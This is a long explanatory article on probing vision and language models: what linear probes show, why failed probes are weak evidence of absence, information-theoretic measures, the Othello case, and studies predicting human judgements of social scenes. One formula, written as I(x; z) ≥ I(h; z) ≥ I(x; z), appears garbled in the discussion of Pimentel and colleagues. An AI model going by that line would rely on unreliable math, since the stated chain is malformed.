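# Testing whether AI models' representations lack variables that predict human behaviour

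## What a probe is, and what it means for a model to encode a variable

Probing is a method for finding out what information an AI model's internal numbers carry about its input. For example, a person watching a silent three-second clip of two people sees at once whether they face each other. A vision model (a neural network that takes images or video as input) turns the same clip into many thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether they carry the direction either body faces. So researchers train a small predictor, called a probe, to recover that direction from the numbers. If the probe succeeds on clips outside its training set, the numbers carried the direction in some form. If it fails, the direction may be missing from the numbers, or the probe or its training data may be at fault. Much of the argument in this field is about which of these explanations is right.

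The clip comes from an experiment in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, in which Qin and Isik (2025) tested 351 vision models on similar clips. They suspected that people judge social scenes from the 3D position and direction of bodies, and that most vision models lack this information. Position and direction are examples of human variables, which are properties of the people in a scene that help predict how people judge or act.

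A neural network works in layers. The first layer receives the pixel values. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, and passes the result on. Training sets the weights. A layer's output for one input is the model's representation of that input at that layer, also called its activations or embedding. A model therefore has many representations of the same clip, and a variable may be easier to recover from some than from others.

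A probing experiment trains only the probe and keeps the model's weights frozen, meaning that they don't change. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

### The steps of an experiment

*Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) used a procedure that Qin and Isik later adopted with small changes.

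Training a probe requires a label for each clip, which is the value the probe should predict. Here, at least ten people rated each clip from 1 to 5 on how much the two people in it face each other, and the label is the average rating. For a physical quantity such as a body's angle, the label would instead come from motion capture or pose-estimation software.

The researchers then run each clip through the frozen model and store the output of every layer. Many vision models accept only still images, so Garcia and colleagues gave those models seven evenly spaced frames and averaged the seven sets of activations into one, a step called pooling. Averaging over time discards movement, but in preliminary analyses, using a single frame or all seven laid end to end gave almost identical results.

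Pooling across the image can lose more information. Suppose the activations at each place in the picture recorded only which way the body there is turned. Two people face to face give one "turned right" and one "turned left". Two people back to back give the same pair, so the average over the image is identical and no probe trained on it could tell the scenes apart. Researchers pool anyway because there are otherwise too many features to handle. Alain and Bengio counted a few million in each of the early layers of one network. Garcia and colleagues reduced theirs with a random projection, which replaces the original activations with about 4,732 random weighted sums of them and nearly preserves the distances between clips.

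Garcia and colleagues chose which layer would represent the model using only the 200 training clips, and kept 50 other clips for the final test. They split the training clips into four parts, fitted a probe for each layer on three parts, scored it on the fourth, and rotated. They then picked the layer with the best score, which could differ from one rating to the next. If they had picked the layer that scored best on the test clips, its score would have been partly due to luck, because there were many layers to choose from.

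Finally, the researchers fit a probe to the chosen layer using all the training clips, predict the labels of the held-out clips, and compare the predictions with the true labels. Qin and Isik dropped the clips on which their pose software failed, which left 177 for training and 47 for testing. With only 47 test clips, a true correlation of 0.5 would produce a measured correlation between about 0.25 and 0.69 in 95% of samples.

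### Ridge regression and its scores

The probe in both studies is linear: its prediction is a weighted sum of the representation's numbers plus a constant. The fitting method is ridge regression, and the documentation of scikit-learn's *Ridge*, a standard software implementation, gives its objective. Choose the weights w that minimise

||y − Hw||² + α||w||²

Here y is the column of labels, one per training clip. H is a table with one row per clip and one column for each number in the representation, and w holds one weight per column, so Hw is the column of predictions. The double bars with the square mean "square every entry and add them up". The first term is therefore the total squared error. (The constant drops out once the researchers have shifted labels and columns to an average of zero.)

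The second term, the penalty, is needed because the probe has 4,732 weights and only 177 or 200 training clips. In general, infinitely many choices of w then fit the training labels perfectly, and most of them predict new clips badly. The penalty grows with the size of the weights, so the fit favours small ones. At α = 0 there is no penalty and the method is ordinary least squares. As α grows, the weights shrink towards zero and every prediction moves towards the average label. Researchers try a range of α values (10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ for Qin and Isik) and keep the one that predicts best within the training data. Ridge regression also favours variables that show up strongly across the representation over those encoded only faintly in some combination of its numbers.

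Two scores are common. The Pearson correlation r measures how closely predictions and labels rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. R² is 1 minus the squared error of the predictions divided by the squared error of always guessing the average label. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the average. On new data, R² can be negative because predictions can be worse than that constant guess, according to scikit-learn's documentation.

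r and R² can differ greatly. If three clips have true ratings of 1, 3 and 5 and the probe predicts 2.8, 3 and 3.2, then r is a perfect 1 while R² is only 0.19. The probe got the order and relative spacing right, but predicted differences only a tenth as large as the true ones. Garcia and colleagues report r, as do Qin and Isik, and r is unaffected by errors of that kind.

Both scores are hard to interpret without a noise ceiling, which is roughly the highest score any model could be expected to reach. Raters disagree, so even an average over ten of them contains noise that no model could predict. Garcia and colleagues use the agreement between raters as the ceiling. A correlation of 0.6 is mediocre if the ceiling is 0.9, but close to the best achievable if the ceiling is 0.62.

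*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines probing formally. A model f maps an input x to an output, and f_l(x) is its representation of x at layer l. A probe g maps f_l(x) to an estimate of some property z. The probe's score depends on f, the data used to train f, g, and the data used to train and test g, so it isn't a property of the model alone.

### Present, decodable, used

Researchers make claims of very different strength when they say that a model "encodes" a variable. A variable is *present* in a representation if some function, however complicated, would recover it. It is *decodable* if a specified kind of probe, trained on a specified amount of data, recovers it on new examples. It is *used* if it causally affects the model's output.

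A variable can be present in a representation without being decodable by a linear probe. For example, a representation of two people side by side might consist of just two numbers, a and b. The first, a, is +1 if the person on the left is turned to the right and −1 if that person is turned to the left, and b records the same for the person on the right. The product ab is then +1 if the two are turned the same way and −1 if they are not, so the representation contains all the information needed to tell. But if all four arrangements are equally common, every weighted sum of a and b has zero correlation with ab, and a linear probe would do no better than chance however many clips it had. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that a linear probe can reach high accuracy only if the relation between representation and target is linear.

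Real networks have the same gap. No layer can add information about the scene that the pixels lacked. By the data processing inequality, if a network computes a representation h from an image x, then I(V; h) ≤ I(V; x), where V is the variable and I is mutual information, a measure of how much information one quantity carries about another. The same holds between layers, so any information about V in a late layer is also present in the earlier layers it depends on.

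Alain and Bengio trained probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, to name the category of the object in a picture. The probes got 94% of held-out images wrong after the network's first block and 31% wrong after the last. Information about the category was present throughout, and the later layers put it into a form that a weighted sum could extract. Pooling may account for part of the difference. Alain and Bengio merged each channel's values across the image before fitting the probes, which left 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last.

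A probe can also decode a variable that the model doesn't use, and the clearest evidence for this comes from language models. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues used linear probes to find where a model's representation encoded grammatical properties such as part of speech. They then projected that information out and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Removing a property that probes could decode well did not always cause a large drop. In another study in Belinkov's review, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property. A vision model that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes might likewise encode the angle of every body in them without using it.

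Removal experiments can also miss information that the model uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that if performance holds up, the model may have relied on a second copy of the information that the removal missed. A variable must be present for the model to use it, but a linear probe may still fail to find it. The model's later layers are non-linear and could compute the product ab, which the probe cannot.

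### The variable and the judgement

A probe's target can be the variable itself, such as the measured angle of a body relative to the camera or to another person. It can also be a human judgement that the variable helps to predict, such as the average rating of how much two people face each other. Papers on social vision use both kinds of target. If a probe fails to predict the judgement, that does not show that the variable is missing from the model's representations.

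One reason is that a linear probe can add its inputs but cannot multiply them together. Whether Anna faces Ben depends on her direction relative to the line from her to him, and the natural way to calculate this multiplies the components of her direction by the components of that line. A linear probe might therefore read both people's positions and directions and still miss "facing". How much this matters depends on the clips. In Qin and Isik's data, ridge regression on positions and directions alone predicted the ratings well. Another reason is that raters respond to more than body angle. A glance or a gesture may raise a rating without any change in that angle.

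The distinction affects how to interpret one of Qin and Isik's results. They tested 4D Humans, a network that reconstructs people's bodies in three dimensions. They also used it to obtain the joint positions for their study, with a second network correcting the depth. Those joint positions predicted "facing" ratings better than nearly all the vision models did. But the network's internal layers, tested with the same procedure as every other model's, predicted all the ratings worse than the average vision model did. Qin and Isik take this to suggest that 4D Humans lacks explicit 3D body representations.

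That is defensible if "explicit" means "readable by a weighted sum", but the information can't be absent from the layers, because the network computes the joints from them. The low score shows that ridge regression on 177 clips failed to predict the ratings well from the layers. Testing whether the layers carry body direction requires a probe with body direction as its target. Qin and Isik ran that kind of probe on the standard vision models. They took the layer that best predicted each rating and tested how well it also predicted 3D positions and directions.

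A probe can predict a variable that the model doesn't encode. For example, people at a dinner table usually face each other, so a probe could predict a high "facing" rating from the model's representation of the table, even if the model doesn't represent which way the people are facing.

### Where probing came from, and how researchers read it

Belinkov traces probing to language research in 2015, when Köhn and Gupta and colleagues, in separate papers, trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio proposed the idea for vision the next year. They mainly used probes to measure how well each layer separates the categories the model had learned to recognise, though they noted that probes could be trained on any labels. Most of the methodological debate since then has been in language research.

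Belinkov's review also reports that people took a high probe score to show the "quality" of a representation, or the "readability" or "extractability" of a property, often without defining the term. They took a low score to show that the property was absent or not usable. Adi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a property no classifier can predict is not encoded, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way". Their correction changes the claim that the property is absent into one closer to saying that it can't be decoded.

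By 2026, the cautious reading of probe results had become standard guidance. Barez and colleagues write that high accuracy shows a property is decodable, while low accuracy suggests either that it is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough. They call it inappropriate to conclude from low accuracy that a property is not encoded. But stronger language still appears in papers. In their abstract, Qin and Isik hypothesize that 3D pose information is "largely absent" from most vision models, though their probes measured only how well a weighted sum of the values in a compressed version of one layer, fitted on 177 clips, predicted ratings and poses on 47 others.

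## What a failed probe can and cannot prove

A probe may fail because the network has discarded the variable, but networks rarely discard information completely. By the data-processing inequality, a representation h carries at most as much information about a variable z as the input x does. It carries less only if the network gives the same representation to inputs that differ in a way that matters for z.

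Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers). They assumed that no two sentences produce the same vectors. A function then exists that takes the vectors back to the sentence. Running that function is one more step of processing, so the inequality applies a second time:

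I(x; z) ≥ I(h; z) ≥ I(x; z)

If no two sentences share a vector, the representation carries exactly as much information about z as the sentence did. Pimentel and colleagues call this assumption mild because there are countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors, so two sentences are very unlikely to get exactly the same vector.

In most sets of clips, no two clips give exactly the same numbers, so a look-up table from representation to label recovers z for all of them, though it would be useless on a new clip. A difference in the seventh decimal place is enough, unless rounding erases it. In this strict sense, almost everything visible in the input is present in almost every layer. So when researchers call a variable "absent", they usually have to mean that a particular family of probes can't decode it.

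Strict absence does occur when scenes with different values of z have identical representations. In the earlier pooling example, face-to-face and back-to-back pairs had the same average. Researchers can establish this by comparing the representations, without training a probe.

A probe's score can't establish it, because the score limits the information only from below. Pimentel and colleagues write the limit as

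I(h; z) ≥ H(z) − H_q(z | h)

Here H(z) is the entropy of z, the uncertainty about z before seeing h. H_q(z | h) is the probe's loss, the average of −log of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The gap between the two sides measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the best possible ones. When a probe fails completely, the right-hand side is about zero, and the formula reduces to I(h; z) ≥ 0, which is true of any representation. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the best-performing probe available, however complex.

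Even the probes that Pimentel and colleagues trained missed information. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. They assumed that a BERT vector determines which word it came from. If so, it must carry at least as much information about the word's part of speech as the fastText vector does. Yet the probes' estimate of that information was higher for BERT in only five of the eleven languages tested. Each probe was the best of 50 neural networks they trained, and the Turkish training set alone had 37,769 words. They attributed the shortfall to limited training data.

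### Usable information and description length

Since mutual information takes no account of how hard z is to extract, several researchers have proposed measures that do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin by fixing a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. They then define

H_V(z | h) = the lowest average loss that any predictor in V achieves when it receives h

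H_V(z | ∅) = the lowest average loss that any predictor in V achieves without receiving h

I_V(h → z) = H_V(z | ∅) − H_V(z | h)

The last quantity is the usable information, also called V-information. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, it equals the best achievable R² multiplied by the variance of z. An R² of zero for the best linear probe therefore means that h contains no information about z that linear probes can use, though it may contain plenty that another family of predictors can use.

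Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow as a network processes its input. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message about an enemy's plans. A spy with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with the plans. For a spy who can't break the code, the encrypted version has almost no usable information, and decryption creates it. Similarly, the later layers of an image classifier can make an object's category readable by a weighted sum.

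Restricting the family also makes the quantity easier to estimate from data. Xu and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, but their guarantee is weak for small data sets. For linear probes, with representations and labels scaled to a length of at most 1, the 95% bound for 177 examples is ±2.6, although the usable information can't exceed 1 in that case. Worst-case bounds like this are usually loose, but bringing this one down to ±0.1 would take about 120,000 examples. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) includes the amount of training data in its definition of information, so the same representation has more information for an observer with more examples.

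Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs. In their set-up, Alice has the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe predicts the labels well, she can send them cheaply. In the version that they call the online code, she sends a first small block of labels without any prediction. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

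L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on all blocks up to i. A probe that learns the rule from few examples gives a short code.

Measuring how many bits it takes to send the tags can reverse the result that accuracy gives. Voita and Titov probed the lowest layer of ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech and then for tags they had assigned at random to each word. The probe was more accurate on the random tags, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but those tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the parts of speech. A second method, which explicitly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the parts of speech.

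When a probe fails, the useful measurement is the number of bits needed to encode each successive block of labels. If the bits per label are still falling at the last block, the probe was still learning when the data ran out, and the null result is weak evidence that the representations lack the variable. If the bits per label have stayed at the level expected from guessing throughout, a little more data is unlikely to change the outcome. Either way, the result holds only for the kind of probe that Alice and Bob agreed on.

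### An angle that a linear probe partly misses

A probe can score poorly on a perfect representation because of the target chosen for it. Suppose a body's angle θ relative to the camera is equally likely to be anything from −180° to 180°, with 0° facing the camera. The representation consists of cos θ and sin θ, which together determine the angle exactly. A researcher trains a linear probe to predict θ itself.

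In radians, the variance of θ is π²/3, or about 3.29. The cosine doesn't help, because it is the same for θ and −θ. The sine has a variance of 1/2 and a covariance with θ of 1, so the best weight on it is 1 ÷ 1/2 = 2, and the best linear prediction is 2 sin θ. The variance of that prediction is 4 × 1/2 = 2. Therefore

R² = 2/(π²/3) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61

More clips won't raise the probe's score, because a body at 10° and a body at 170° have the same sine. The probe predicts about 20° for both, although one person faces the camera and the other faces away.

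If the researcher instead trains two linear probes, one for cos θ and one for sin θ, both reach an R² of 1, and the arctangent function turns their predictions back into the angle. A linear probe fits the raw angle less well because the angle jumps from 180° to −180° between two nearly identical poses. If every body in the data is within 90° of facing the camera, the jump never occurs and a linear probe for the raw angle reaches an R² of about 0.99. The same representation can therefore look almost perfect or mediocre, depending on which poses the data set includes.

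### Two people in an arbitrary order

In the next example, as with the product ab earlier, a linear probe gets nothing at all. A representation describes two people, and which of them it lists first is random. Let d₁ be +1 if person 1 is turned to the right of the picture and −1 if that person is turned to the left, and let d₂ be the same for person 2. Let p be +1 if person 1 is standing on the left and −1 if person 1 is standing on the right. All eight combinations are equally common. Then

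facing score = p(d₁ − d₂)/2

is +1 if the two are face to face, −1 if they are back to back, and 0 if they are turned the same way.

When d₁ is +1, the score is 0 if d₂ is also +1 and equals p if d₂ is −1. Since p is +1 as often as −1, the score averages 0 in these scenes. It also averages 0 when d₁ is −1, so d₁ is uncorrelated with the score, and the same argument works for d₂. p is uncorrelated with the score too, because d₁ and d₂ have the same average, which makes the score average 0 whichever side person 1 is on. Every weighted sum of p, d₁ and d₂ is therefore uncorrelated with the score, and the best linear probe has an R² of 0, although the three numbers determine the score exactly.

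Listing the people from left to right solves the problem. If d_L and d_R are the directions of the left and right person, the score is (d_L − d_R)/2. This is a weighted sum, so a linear probe reaches an R² of 1.

Another solution is to let the probe use the products p·d₁ and p·d₂ as inputs. This is easy in a toy example. But a representation of 4,732 numbers, the size that Garcia and colleagues used, has about 11 million such products, and a probe with 11 million weights is hard to fit on 177 clips. More flexible probes also make successes harder to interpret. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that if the probe can be any function, a good score may come from the probe's power. The paper's criterion for an acceptable family of probes is that rotating, stretching or shifting the representation should not change which functions the family contains. Linear probes meet this criterion,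 and so do probes that use all the products of two numbers.

### The Othello case

Something like the second example happened in research on language models. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had an internal record of the board.

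Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify every square of the board as black, white or empty. The probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, compared with 27% to 29% on a network with random weights. They concluded that if the model represented the board, the representation did "not have a simple linear form". Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer. They still got more than 25% wrong on the random network, so their flexibility alone couldn't explain their success.

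A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg probed the same model in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. At the best layer, linear probes for these labels were 99.6% accurate. In the same comparison, linear probes for black and white were 75.0% accurate, and non-linear probes 98.7%.

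A disc's colour depends on whose disc it is and whose turn it is. If +1 stands for "mine" and for black's turn, and −1 for "yours" and for white's turn, then multiplying the two values gives +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Because turns alternate, a linear probe that can read both factors still learns almost nothing about colour. The scores fit this account. Li and colleagues report that about 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours at random would be right about 76% of the time.

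The model also used the "mine" and "yours" directions. Nanda and colleagues added them to the activations to change the owner of a single disc, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. This intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reached between 90.8% and 99.5% accuracy across the layers, and they worked even on a model with one layer.

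Nanda and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the earlier ones, which is right for black and white. But it would have been wrong to conclude in 2022 that the model had no linear representation of the board. A vision model might similarly represent whether a person is turned *towards the other person* rather than whether they are turned to the right. Being turned right is the product of that variable and the side the other person is on, so a linear probe for "turned right" could fail at every layer of a model that represents facing very clearly.

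### Small samples and other causes of false nulls

A linear probe can also miss a perfectly linear variable if there are too few clips. The number of test clips matters because it determines how precisely the researchers can measure the correlation r between predictions and labels. With n test clips, an approximate 95% interval for the true correlation is

tanh(atanh r ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

Atanh stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that the sampling error is about the same size everywhere, and tanh converts the result back to a correlation. With Qin and Isik's 47 test clips, a measured correlation of exactly 0 gives an interval from −0.29 to 0.29. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 385 clips.

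The formula treats the clips as independent and the probe as fixed, so it leaves out variation from the training set. A different set of 177 training clips would have produced a different probe, perhaps a much better or worse one.

This second problem can be the larger one. Suppose a representation has 4,732 uncorrelated numbers that all vary equally, and one of them exactly equals the variable. A probe with a weight of 1 on that number and 0 on the rest would be perfect, but ridge regression can recover only part of those weights from 177 training clips. The expected correlation on new clips is about √(177/4,732), or 0.19, and changing the penalty hardly affects it. On 47 test clips, a measured correlation of 0.19 has a confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.45, so the researchers would report a null result for a variable that the representation encodes perfectly. Reaching a correlation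 of 0.9 would take about 3,800 training clips.

In real representations, unlike in the example, most of the variation lies along relatively few directions. A variable that produces a lot of that variation is much easier to find than in the example, and one that produces little of it can be harder. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) works out a threshold of this kind for linear probes on language models, below which a null result isn't meaningful.

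A probe can also fail because researchers applied it at the wrong point in the model. Nanda and colleagues tested whether a linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones at two points inside the first layer of the Othello model. The probe was 76.8% accurate before the attention step, which brings in information from earlier moves, and 98.9% accurate immediately after it. Pooling, by contrast, can hide information that a probe could have read just before it.

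Noisy labels lower the score of even a perfect probe. If half of the variance in the labels is noise, every correlation with them is multiplied by √0.5, so a true 0.6 becomes 0.42. A target that hardly varies also lowers R², even if the probe is just as accurate in degrees. Suppose a probe's typical error is 10°. If the angles in the data have a standard deviation of 40°, its R² is 1 − 10²/40² = 0.94. If most people in the data face the camera and the standard deviation is only 10°, its R² is 0.

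A judgement can also be the wrong target for testing a physical variable, as with the layers of 4D Humans.

### Whether repeated failures add up

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when many probes fail. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares probing to a scavenger hunt. An adult can surely follow any clues that a child can, and may also succeed where the child gets stuck. Likewise, a small probe's failure is poor evidence that a larger network can't access the information. But Yetman argues that if every probe researchers try fails, they have "strong (though defeasible) evidence" that the information isn't there. The evidence is defeasible because a later success would overturn it.

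Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, are more sceptical about trained probes in general. They argue that the result depends on the type of probe, the fitting procedure and the random starting weights. In their tests, ten runs of the same two-layer probe on the same task differed by up to 7.88 percentage points. They propose studying the representation's geometry instead, with a method that groups training examples with the same label into clusters and merges the clusters as long as no merged cluster overlaps one with a different label. If this leaves one cluster per label, a linear probe can separate the training data. If it leaves many more, the boundaries between labels are probably curved.

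The evidence on random starting weights applies to neural-network probes. For logistic regression, a linear probe, the ten runs differed by only 0.22 to 0.66 points. Ridge regression has a single solution for a given data set and penalty, so its starting weights don't matter. Differences of a few points also can't explain why a probe scores at chance.

Zhou and Srikumar's method also wouldn't help much with small sets of clips. With 177 clips and 4,732 numbers per clip, a linear boundary can almost always separate the training clips, even if they are labeled at random, so the clustering would report one cluster per label whether or not the representation was related to the variable. Their point about the type of probe is stronger. In their experiments, a linear probe was best for some representations and a two-layer network for others, so researchers who use only one type may rank representations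 wrongly.

Yetman's claim depends on how likely each probe was to detect the variable if the representation encoded it, and on whether the probes would fail for different reasons. Suppose each probe would detect the variable 80% of the time if it were encoded, and never if it weren't. One failure then multiplies the odds that the variable is absent by 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, and three independent failures multiply them by 125. If each probe had only a 10% chance of detecting an encoded variable, three independent failures would multiply the odds by less than 1.4.

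Failed probes are even weaker evidence when their failures share a cause. Li and colleagues' linear probes did badly at all eight layers of two trained Othello models, but all sixteen failures can be traced to the labels, so the other fifteen added almost nothing to the first. Qin and Isik tested hundreds of vision models, but used the same clips, labels and linear method for every probe. Their results are good evidence about how those models compare under that test, but much weaker evidence that the variable is missing from any of them.

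Trying a different kind of probe is more informative and sometimes changes the answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly. In most settings, non-linear probes did about as well as linear ones. But for one model that reasoned at length before answering, the non-linear probe scored 0.76 and the linear one 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar result, in which a non-linear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than linear ones in several languages.

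*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which studies vectors that make a language model perform a task when researchers add them to its activations, is a harder case. In ten cases the vector worked, but applying the model's own output layer to the intermediate activations did not reveal the answer. A two-layer probe found the answer in five of these cases, and every decoder failed in the other five. Those five don't refute Yetman, because the vector may only start a computation that later layers finish, in which case the intermediate activations didn't yet contain the answer.

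Another problem with Yetman's conclusion is that he defines carrying information as having mutual information above zero, and Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that an unpooled layer will almost always have some. Repeated probe failures can't show that it has none, but they can show that a variable isn't easy to extract, which is what most researchers want to know.

*Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) shows how far even a careful null result is from proving absence. The researchers tested whether the final layer of Cloe, a language model with weights restricted to three values, still held knowledge that its 16-bit teacher model had. A linear probe on that layer answered 26.19% of 14,042 four-choice exam questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. The same kind of probe on the teacher reached 43.76%. The researchers also checked the probe on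 artificial data, where it scored 100% when they planted a linear signal and about chance when there was none. They concluded that the information was "substantially absent" from Cloe's representation.

This null result is much more convincing than most because the test set was large and the probe had worked on a comparable model. But the planted signal was linear, so the check couldn't show whether the probe would miss an answer that Cloe encoded as a product, as the Othello model did with colour. The experiment supports the claim that a linear probe trained on 8,000 questions could extract almost nothing from Cloe's final layer.

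## How well model representations predict human judgements of social scenes

Researchers look for body orientation in vision models because it affects how people see a scene. *The Two-Body Inversion Effect* reports that participants recognised two bodies more accurately when they faced each other than when they faced away. Turning the picture upside down made recognition of facing pairs much worse, but had no comparable effect on pairs facing away. McMahon and Isik (2023), in *Seeing social interactions*, review further experiments in which people found facing pairs faster in visual search and remembered them better. Papeo (2020), in *Twos in human visual perception*, argues that vision encodes the spatial relations between bodies as efficiently as it encodes single faces and bodies. A rival explanation of the search results is that faces and bodies direct attention like arrows, so two of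 them pointing inwards are easy to find. On either explanation, the viewer's visual system must register which way the bodies point.

People can tell very quickly whether two bodies are facing each other. Mello, Decroix and colleagues (2026), in *The Processing Stages for Social Interaction Recognition*, showed people pairs of computer-generated figures for between 17 and 167 milliseconds, then covered them with a pattern that cut off further processing. One group said whether they had seen bodies or chairs, another whether the bodies faced each other, and a third whether the bodies were fighting or dancing. In the first experiment, the group judging facing was as accurate as the group telling bodies from chairs at every duration. With 33 milliseconds of viewing, both were already more accurate than the group judging fighting or dancing.

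Gandolfo, Abassi and colleagues (2024) used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left extrastriate body area, a region of visual cortex that responds to bodies. This reduced the inversion effect for face-to-face pairs, which is causal evidence that the area contributes to the effect.

Observers also use the distance between two people to infer whether they are interacting and what their relationship is, according to *The perception of interpersonal distance is distorted by the Müller-Lyer illusion*. McMahon and Isik call facing, distance and coordinated motion "social primitives". They argue that a viewer must detect at least one of them to recognise an interaction, but that these cues alone don't make an interaction. For example, strangers on a crowded train may stand close and face each other without interacting.

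Researchers have used a method very like probing on neurons. In *Integration of head and body orientations in the macaque superior temporal sulcus*, monkeys looked at a computer-generated monkey whose head and body could turn independently. The researchers recorded from the superior temporal sulcus (STS), a groove along the side of the brain, and trained a linear classifier on the firing of 60 units (single neurons or small groups of them). The classifier identified which of eight directions the whole animal faced with 89% to 93% accuracy (chance is 12.5%). When the picture was upside down, accuracy fell to between 71% and 82%.

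A harder test was to decode the angle between head and body, regardless of which way the animal faced. Every head direction and every body direction occurred in both classes, so neither was enough by itself to identify the class. With 430 units from the front part of the STS, the classifier distinguished a head aligned with the body from one turned backwards about 90% of the time. It did much worse at distinguishing left from right head turns. The brain must have that information somewhere, because head direction and body direction together determine the angle. If those recordings had come from a vision model, a researcher could easily have reported the variable as missing.

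### The clips

Most of the evidence on vision models comes from the 250 silent clips described earlier. McMahon, Bonner and Isik (2023) assembled them from a public video collection for *Hierarchical organization of social action features along the lateral visual pathway*. The clips show everyday actions by exactly two people, because the number of people in a scene would otherwise vary along with many other features. For "facing", online raters answered the question "To what extent are the people facing each other?", which doesn't specify whether to judge by bodies, heads or eyes.

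Four other people watched the clips in a brain scanner over four two-hour sessions. They saw each training clip 9 or 10 times and each test clip 18 or 20 times, so the researchers could average out noise.

The features are correlated, as they are in life. Ratings of scene size strongly predict ratings of the distance between people, and ratings of how much people face each other somewhat predict ratings of communication. McMahon and colleagues chose not to remove these correlations because the clips would then have looked unlike ordinary interactions. That is reasonable for studying the brain, but it makes the clips less suitable for testing whether a model represents a particular variable.

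McMahon and colleagues then tested which ratings predicted brain activity that the other features could not. Ratings of facing did so in the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to objects. In the STS, only ratings of communication did so reliably. The researchers suggest that the visual system uses facing and distance as early cues to whether people are interacting.

### Vision models and language models

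Garcia and colleagues ran 348 image models and eight video models on these clips, using the pooling, random projection and ridge regression described earlier. They also tested more than 20 language models, giving them one-sentence captions instead of the clips. In total, 150 people wrote the captions, at least five per clip, and the researchers averaged each language model's representations of a clip's captions.

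Many vision models reached the noise ceiling in predicting ratings of scene size but did much worse on several of the social ratings. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual ratings on the 50 test clips for three of the models. DeiT3-L is an image classifier. CLIP ViT-L/14, trained to match images with text, had the highest average of any vision model. MiniLM, a small language model, had the highest average of all.

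| Rating | CLIP ViT-L/14 (images) | DeiT3-L (images) | MiniLM (captions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Distance between people | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Facing each other | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Action directed at an object | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Acting jointly | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Communicating | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Pleasantness | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

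An image model scored highest on each of scene size, distance and facing, but no class of model was significantly better on average. A language model scored highest on each of the other five ratings. On average, language models did better than image models on three of these (acting jointly, pleasantness and emotional intensity), but their advantage on the other two (communication and object-directed actions) was not statistically significant.

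The top scores should be read with some caution. Garcia and colleagues point out that the best model is more likely to be an image model because so many of the models tested were. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only fifty clips. By the formula for correlations given earlier, the 95% interval is 0.64 to 0.87 for CLIP's 0.78 on facing, and 0.42 to 0.77 for DeiT3-L's 0.63.

Garcia and colleagues compared image models and found no clear effect of architecture, training data or whether training included text. Larger models were hardly better at predicting judgements of facing, with a correlation of 0.11 between a model's number of parameters and its score. These results may arise because the models all lack the same thing, or because they were all evaluated on the same test.

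### What the captions add

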